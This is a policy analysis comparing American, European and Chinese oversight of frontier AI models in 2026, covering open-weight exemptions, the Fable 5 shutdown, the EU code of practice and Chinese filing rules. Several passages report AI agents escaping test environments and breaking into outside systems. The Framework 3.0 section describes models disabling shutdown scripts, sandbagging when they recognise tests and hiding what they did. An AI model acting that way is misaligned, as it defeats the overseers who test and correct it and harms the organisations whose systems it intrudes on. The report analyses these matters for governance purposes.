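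The argument that open releases need different controls is a reasonable objection to a review of safeguards, but not to the NSA's benchmark, which measures capability and is just as informative for an open model. Thirty days' warning that a model could break into a common type of industrial controller would give utilities time to prepare. The need for different controls is a good reason to respond differently if an open model gets a bad result.

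Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that open models should face the same tests as closed ones. He begins with Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, a contractor's mistake gave the closed version 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the tests that 1.1 would face.

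MacCarthy's larger proposal is to require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules or be banned from the US market. The journalist Tony Peng argues that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of these companies. A ban would push dangerous models into underground markets like those for stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies would avoid. Enforcing it abroad would require cooperation from other countries, above all China, and MacCarthy thinks a condition on market access would give Washington something to bargain with.

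I find the reply on enforcement only half convincing.

It holds for businesses and casual users, which helps with accidents and careless deployment, but it does much less about a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. The proposal is stronger as a way of getting information, because foreign developers now have no reason to submit to tests and it would give them one. It is doubtful that a Chinese laboratory would hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency for the sake of the US market, though a civilian tester might have a better chance.

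Others object to the exemption on commercial grounds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and that the administration seems to fear a closed American oligopoly more than Chinese competition. On this view the exemption favours Chinese models, because they avoid the review that their strongest American competitors face. The advantage is probably modest, since a month's delay to an American model would not change the low price of Chinese models or how easy they are to adapt. Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown researcher interviewed for *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026), attributes their popularity mainly to these two qualities.

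Ending the exemption would not by itself bring in Chinese developers, either. Moonshot could ignore a voluntary review that covered open models as easily as it can ignore the current one. For now, the exemption mainly keeps the government from learning early about American open models.

### How voluntary the regime is for those inside

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department instructed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The instruction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

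Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which apparently prompted the government's directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. It adds that the US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch. More than a hundred security leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The administration gives a different account. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats an anonymous official's description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

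The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule on military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national. The department also had to treat answering a prompt as an export of technology, although the user never receives the weights. Both models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

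OpenAI's next release followed a similar course without an order. On 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these two cases that the programme is voluntary in name only. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the result an involuntary approval regime, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute uses similar language.

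The description is fair for June and July, because two companies held back products until officials agreed. Both cases came before the framework was complete. Later events are harder to judge because the White House publishes neither participants nor outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has refused a request, or what followed if it did.

The pressure works only on some developers. Officials could order Anthropic to cut off access because Anthropic runs the service. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export licensing, because nobody can contain them once they are published. The government therefore has the most power over the companies that already give it the most information. As worded, its order to Anthropic also covered foreign testers such as UK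 AISI staff, who had examined the model for weeks.

By autumn the administration had returned to persuasion. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and OpenAI's president, signed a two-page accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Meta and NVIDIA release open-weight models, so the accord may cover some models that the framework exempts. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and no foreign company signed it.

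### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals members had put forward by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the furthest along. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.
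- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions.

It is unclear whether any of them would reach foreign developers in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft FRONTIER grew out of defines a frontier developer partly by gross revenue above $50 million. That revenue test does not depend on nationality, so a large Chinese company could meet it. Enforcement would be harder, because evaluators cannot work inside a laboratory in Beijing without China's consent, and an American court would struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets in the United States.

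If a requirement for approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, applied to making a model available in the United States, regulators could enforce it against American hosting platforms and cloud companies even when the developer ignored them. This would be close to MacCarthy's condition on market access, and would be similarly weak against anyone who already has a copy. The requirement remains hypothetical, because any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

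## The European Union: a voluntary code tied to the market

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can do many kinds of task. It applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Chinese laboratory that sells a model in Germany therefore has the same duties as a French one. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign must still obey the law and show that they comply some other way.

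### What the law requires

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the market its provider. According to the table of duties in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" has four further duties:

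- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- monitor, report and deal with serious incidents
- protect the model against cyberattack

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider should notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, according to *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises these models. The provider can argue that its model is harmless despite the computing power. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from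 its scientific panel.

The power to designate matters because efficient developers can stay under the threshold. Training takes very roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and many large open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters on any one token. A model that uses 40 billion at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, around a third of the threshold, even if it has a trillion parameters in total. Later training adds to this, but outsiders usually can't calculate the total because developers don't publish the inputs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which three civil-society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

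Open-weight models get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open-source, the provider need not keep the technical documentation or inform businesses that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk, whereas the American framework exempts open-weight models however capable they are. The European rule makes more sense for safety, because the AI Office's notice may arrive while the developer can still hold back the weights.

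A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. Free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement too, unless they pose systemic risk.

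### What the code of practice adds

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than a thousand interested parties. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes it as a tool to help companies comply while other bodies write the technical standards. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the small number of companies with systemic-risk models.

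That chapter turns the four short duties into a routine that a company can follow and the AI Office can check. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main parts. A company writes and updates a safety framework, assesses each model's dangerous capabilities, adds safeguards and protects the weights from theft. It also reports incidents on a schedule that depends on their severity and protects staff who raise concerns. The risks covered include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American state bills leave out. Seoul's signatories had promised many of the same things, but nobody was responsible for checking. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

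The Act does not require companies to hire outside evaluators, so developers still do most of the testing themselves. The code also creates no new legal duties. Signatories gain predictability and less paperwork, which matter most to companies that expect attention from the AI Office.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also applies regardless of a developer's nationality. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. They must disclose whether they used an outside auditor but are not required to use one. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. An efficient Chinese laboratory is therefore more likely to fall under the European rules than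 the Californian ones.

### Who has signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's official list, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had 21 full signatories in September 2026.

| Position on the code | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Writer, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta |
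| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Absent from the list | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, Tencent, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, G42, NVIDIA |

Meta called the code too restrictive and said Europe was on the wrong path. TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the other two chapters for "overreach". xAI has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer has signed any part of the code.

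Chinese model makers also stayed away from a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed by August 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, named only one Chinese company among the signatories, the computer maker Lenovo. According to the commentary, signing would help the model makers win European customers but might bring them into conflict with China's limits on sending advanced model weights abroad, while staying out leaves them with higher compliance costs and no say in how the rules develop.

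### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers over any provider, whether or not the company signed the code. The Commission can ask for information or for access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would extend access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model.

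Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum gives the rule some force against a laboratory with little revenue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns its clients that refusing a request, or answering it inaccurately, can itself lead to enforcement.

For now, the AI Office prefers informal talks with companies and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These include DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025.

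The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Such requests come before any formal investigation. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the recipients. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions on their four extra duties.

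The companies named in later reports are American. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

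The Commission has announced no measure against a Chinese model. Fortune (2026) expected the AI Office to monitor DeepSeek, among other companies, and Chinese developers may well be among the Asian recipients of the August requests, though those recipients could also be South Korean. The contrast with the American cases may partly reflect the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, which gave the AI Office something to ask about. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar incident and kept it private, the AI Office would have to learn of it from a whistleblower, a customer or the victim.

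The law also has a gap that affects developers everywhere. Its duties start when a company puts a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before then. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), another Chinese legal commentary, argues that this may exempt the models that caused the summer's incidents, because the companies were still testing them. Lawyers in Europe have raised the same objection. The Act's two-week notice lets the AI Office learn about a powerful model early, but it is unsettled whether the safety duties bind the developer at that stage.

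Other EU bodies have started to examine Chinese models. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes work at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The research centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access. Its study also covers leading American and European systems, which could make the results comparable across countries. However, safety and security are not the study's main focus, and the work starts from weights that anyone can download.

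Staff numbers may limit how much of this the AI Office can take on. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and it has since been adding 38 people to monitor companies. Larger developers had also been slow to help before the powers took effect. In March, an official complained that they hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

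### Mistral as a test

Mistral is a good test of whether companies that belong to a regime also follow good practice. The company is French, so the AI Office can question it without a foreign government's help, and it signed every chapter of the code as well as the Seoul commitments. Mistral also joined Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz in backing a July 2025 letter that asked the EU to delay the rules, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). A company can ask for a delay and still obey the rules once they apply, so the letter is weak evidence about Mistral's conduct.

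Mistral's failure to publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul is stronger evidence. Meta, which refused the European code entirely, did publish one. Meta has therefore disclosed more than Mistral about which capabilities would make it hold back a model, although it has since weakened its promises.

Mistral may have a partial legal excuse. In October it released Large 4, which it described as the strongest open-weight model built outside China. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, Mistral must meet all four systemic-risk duties and should follow the code's safety chapter. If training took fewer, and the licence qualifies as open-source, the law mainly requires the copyright policy and the training summary. As explained above, the model's size does not settle which case applies.

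Mistral may also have sent the AI Office unpublished risk assessments. The latest check that found no framework predates both enforcement and Large 4, so it may be out of date. But confidential assessments are little help to a company that runs Mistral's models in a factory. Signing the code has probably made Mistral more answerable to a regulator but not yet more open with its users.

### Weights without a seller

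A law tied to the market works best when companies in that market have something to lose, as Alibaba does. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen models into its industrial software, so Alibaba would lose European customers if it were fined or its sales were banned.

A developer that only posts weights online is harder to reach. Suppose a Spanish hospital downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers. The developer has arguably put the model on the EU market, since Europeans can download it, but it may have no office, staff or revenue there. If the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold and has an open-source licence, the developer doesn't need a European representative, so the AI Office has nobody in the EU to contact. Above the threshold, the law requires a representative, but a developer that ignores this would still be hard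 to fine. The hospital did not build the model, so it could not answer questions about how the developer trained or tested it.

According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a business that modifies a model can become responsible for meeting transparency obligations and for notifying the Commission if the model carries systemic risk. This gives the AI Office a European company to question, but that company can describe only its own changes and has no record of whether the original developer tested the model's ability to help make biological weapons.

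The Commission could ask Hugging Face or a cloud company to remove a dangerous model. Like the American ban that MacCarthy proposed, removal would not affect copies people already have, and it would hurt European businesses that depend on cheap Chinese models. The Estonian company Floxy, for example, cut its costs by about 92 percent when it moved to DeepSeek. The American order that shut down Anthropic's models in June gave other businesses another reason to want software that no foreign government can switch off.

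Some European companies may not know that they use a Chinese model. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports regulators' concern that companies take on the risks of Chinese AI unwittingly, through tools or "open-source" software built on it. These companies cannot look up the model's known flaws, and if their product causes harm, they won't know which developer to tell. The AI Office has opened a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models to report suspected violations, but a business has to find out whose model it is running before it can report the right developer.

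## China: company pledges, filing and state standards

When nobody in Europe sells or supports a Chinese model, the best evidence about its risks comes from what the developer and the authorities did in China. Companies there sign pledges through an industry alliance and can submit models to a state think tank for testing. They must also register any chatbot or similar service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching it to the public on the mainland. This registration, called filing, is compulsory, so it is stricter than anything expected of OpenAI or Google under the American framework, and it checks for different dangers.

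### The industry pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides, led the effort. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments. Singer compared them with the Seoul commitments and found some identical language.

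| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess models before deployment, with outside red-teaming | Red-team models to find severe threats |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risks, and shelve a model if no safeguard is enough | Not a focus |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and share sensitive details with "trusted actors" | Tell governments and the public about capabilities, limitations and risks |
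| Organisation | Set up internal structures for safety | Set up internal structures for safety |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights | More detailed security requirements for data and critical infrastructure |
| Open-source releases | No separate clause | Adopt appropriate safety measures |
| Research | Study risks and apply AI to global challenges | Study risks and apply AI to global challenges |

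The main difference is the thresholds. A company that signed only the Chinese pledge has promised to look for dangerous abilities, such as guiding an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and to be open about risks, but it has not promised to stop at any set threshold. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy and had only recently ended a crackdown on technology companies.

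The clause on open-source releases is an advantage of the Chinese text, although it leaves each developer to decide which measures are appropriate.

State involvement gives the pledge more weight than a purely private promise. In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline, and Chinese regulators later built on them in their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an alliance pledge may therefore be agreeing to an early version of its future legal duties. Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed separate alliance commitments on agent safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI.

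### Filing and its tests

The filing requirement comes from interim measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot. The company sends the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local officials run their own tests before the national office decides.

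TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, described what the assessment should contain in a 2024 technical document that later became the basis of a national standard. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, in five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or damage national unity
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets
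- harm to other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special safety needs, such as medical advice

Testers put a sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers have to be acceptable. The model should also decline at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics. The 5 percent limit stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

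In the same document, TC260 asked companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but none of the pass marks depends on this. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens could pass by refusing to share it. Testing for refusals is reasonable for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, but it reveals little about the same model after someone has downloaded the weights and removed the refusals.

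The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without filing.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

China's official account of AI risk is much broader than the filing test. TC260 publishes an updated framework each September under the CAC's guidance. It drafted the third version with research institutes and companies and released it on 14 September 2026, according to an announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

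The earlier versions already covered loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to the 2024 framework, whose drafters did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this version also responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models and kept the Communist Party's long-standing concern with AI-generated content.

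In the new version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee treats some of these dangers as present ones. A model pursuing a goal may seize system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get around its safeguards. It may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions. A boxed passage gives cases from industry reports:

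- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done to get a better verdict.
- Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

TC260 names no companies, but the last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety testing. China's own tests have the same problem, because a model that recognises an official exam could hide the behaviour examiners are looking for. TNW's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported in June that Chinese models were already adjusting their behaviour in this way.

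TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards. A separate part covers agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement. Most of these concerns would be familiar to American safety researchers.

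The AI Safety Governance Framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says in an interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, and that companies that follow it may win more trust from customers. The law firm MoFo similarly describes TC260's practice guides as help with implementation rather than binding regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

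In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued more specific guidelines for agents. Under these, developers should become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, while users keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times also reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and allow for outside bodies to test open models. Neither provision requires developers to accept outside testing before release.

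### Tests by state bodies

CAICT started its safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance to recruit companies. For 2026 it invited them to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, lists tests of coding models, AI smartphones, model development platforms and the use of agents in security work. One test measures how much of its coding an AI system does on its own. That could be relevant to loss of control, though Ding found few details in the announcement.

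Past rounds have found serious problems. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but did not name the models in most results. A hospital choosing between two Qwen models could learn that 11 of the 15 were at medium or high risk, but not whether either of its candidates was among them. CAICT ran the tests and knows each model's rating, so the information is missing only because CAICT did not disclose it.

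In a later report reviewing its tests, CAICT again gave results without naming the models. One Chinese reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher when testers tried to induce it. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group. About 6 percent of R1's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of content security risk. Western laboratories tend to check written reasoning for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone.

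Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes what appears to be the same CAICT report. CAICT acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. It also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. This is the closest that CAICT's published work comes to a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it measures whether a model will help an attacker, not how much damage the attacker could then do.

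A second state body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building another benchmark in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the centre, which the industry ministry leads, was recruiting companies and experts for the work. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, using automated attacks and human checks. The tests will include attempts to get past safeguards. The plan lists 31 risks in five categories, the same totals as the filing document, so the centre probably took its list from there. Biological weapons and autonomous hacking are not among the six headings, although "trustworthiness" might cover some tests of how an agent behaves.

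### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, rather than any of these bodies, represents China abroad on AI safety. Chinese institutions launched the coalition alongside the Paris summit, and its members include CAICT. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as China's version of the safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere, and as a pivotal step for China's governance of frontier AI. A foreign institute with an urgent finding about a Chinese model could contact the association, which would have to pass the finding to a member or a ministry that could act on it.

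China may be shifting its diplomatic effort to a World AI Cooperation Organization. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in late 2025 as a way to coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards. Geopolitechs expects it to replace the association as China's main diplomatic channel, and TC260 encourages its use in Framework 3.0. A body that coordinates many governments' policies could carry more political weight than a coalition of research institutes, but it would not necessarily be a better place to exchange technical findings, particularly if the United States stays out.

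### Draft export controls on hacking tools

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Xinhua reported that the ban would cover AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, while exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would require a licence. The ban would also cover AI models trained on Chinese "core data", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson said controls on the malicious-code technology were needed because non-state actors could obtain it and attack critical infrastructure.

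The public could comment until 15 November, but part of the scheme applied immediately. MOFCOM's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, including transfers already under way. They must state the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value. A change of ownership that puts the technology under foreign control also counts as a transfer.

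The controls mostly exempt open-weight releases. They leave out technology that is already public, and companies that open-source restricted technology would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* accordingly said in the headline of its October analysis that the controls were not the end of open weights. However, many general-purpose models can write malicious code, and it is unclear whether the ban would cover such a model before release or only tools built for the purpose. If it covered the model, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to test for hacking ability before release, because the result would determine whether they could publish.

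Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the proposals do not cover access through programming interfaces but do cover installing restricted technology on computers abroad. Foreign testers could therefore still examine a closed Chinese model through its public service. The commerce ministry would learn which restricted technologies were leaving the country and where they were going, but its registration form does not cover safety results.

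### Imitation and convergence

Singer concluded from the overlap with the Seoul text that Chinese developers were converging with Western ones. Beijing often introduces an international idea under a domestic label first, because policies need Chinese roots to be legitimate at home. On this account, the alliance's pledge prepared companies to join a global consensus later. The alliance probably borrowed directly from the Seoul text, since its pledge appeared seven months later, shares some of the wording, and in places covers the same subjects in the same order.

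The Chinese signatories' poor record on the Seoul commitments counts against the argument. The pledge also includes everything in the Seoul text except the part that could force a company to hold back a product. Companies can easily copy each other's language, and a foreign reader can learn little about what a laboratory has tested from shared terms like "red-teaming" and "transparency".

Concordia AI reported in September and October 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's offensive hacking skills and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, points to public remarks by DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie on safety evaluation and responsible deployment. The companies' actions look more like convergence than the pledge did, because a company gives something up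 when it stages a release or weakens a model's hacking skills. No new Chinese rule required these actions. Pressure from customers, fear of American sanctions and the summer's incidents may explain them just as well as imitation does.

### Passing the rules without a dangerous-capability evaluation

Critics of the Chinese system can argue that its rules govern what AI produces and how people use it, but not the most dangerous abilities of the underlying model. The binding laws support this criticism. *China AI Note*, a Beijing lawyer's summary (Duan, 2026), lists statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, followed by rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a more recent proposal that covers digital avatars and their labels. According to Concordia AI, the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no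 binding duties for AI developers, and the AI emergency response standard does not explicitly address frontier risks.

A company could release a dangerous model without breaking any of these rules. Suppose a model gives expert help with a pathogen once its refusals are removed. It would pass filing because it refuses the test questions. The company need not register for CAICT's tests, and Framework 3.0 is only guidance. If the company signed the alliance's pledge, it promised to red-team its models, but nobody checks how thoroughly it does so. The company could then publish the weights. None of these rules would require it to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, or to report the results to a health ministry.

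Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, broadly confirms this. In an interview that ChinAI relays, Zhang explains that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. They rely mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government promptly. Because of this reporting, officials in Beijing may know of dangers that no published test reveals, though that depends on laboratories having looked for them.

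Chinese authorities care about more than political content. Framework 3.0, the agent guidelines and the draft export controls all address autonomous or malicious hacking. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that AI should always remain under human control. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion at Stanford, found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about models with goals of their own or about control in a broader political sense. In either case, the leaders' concern has not yet led to a compulsory test.

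Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts consider their country's system fairly comprehensive, with several agencies involved, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. Some ask why Washington should lead the conversation on safety. This is a fair reply to American critics, because no federal law requires American laboratories to run dangerous-capability evaluations either, although California and the European Union have binding rules. China's compulsory check before launch is shallower than the tests that a few companies in the United States agree to.

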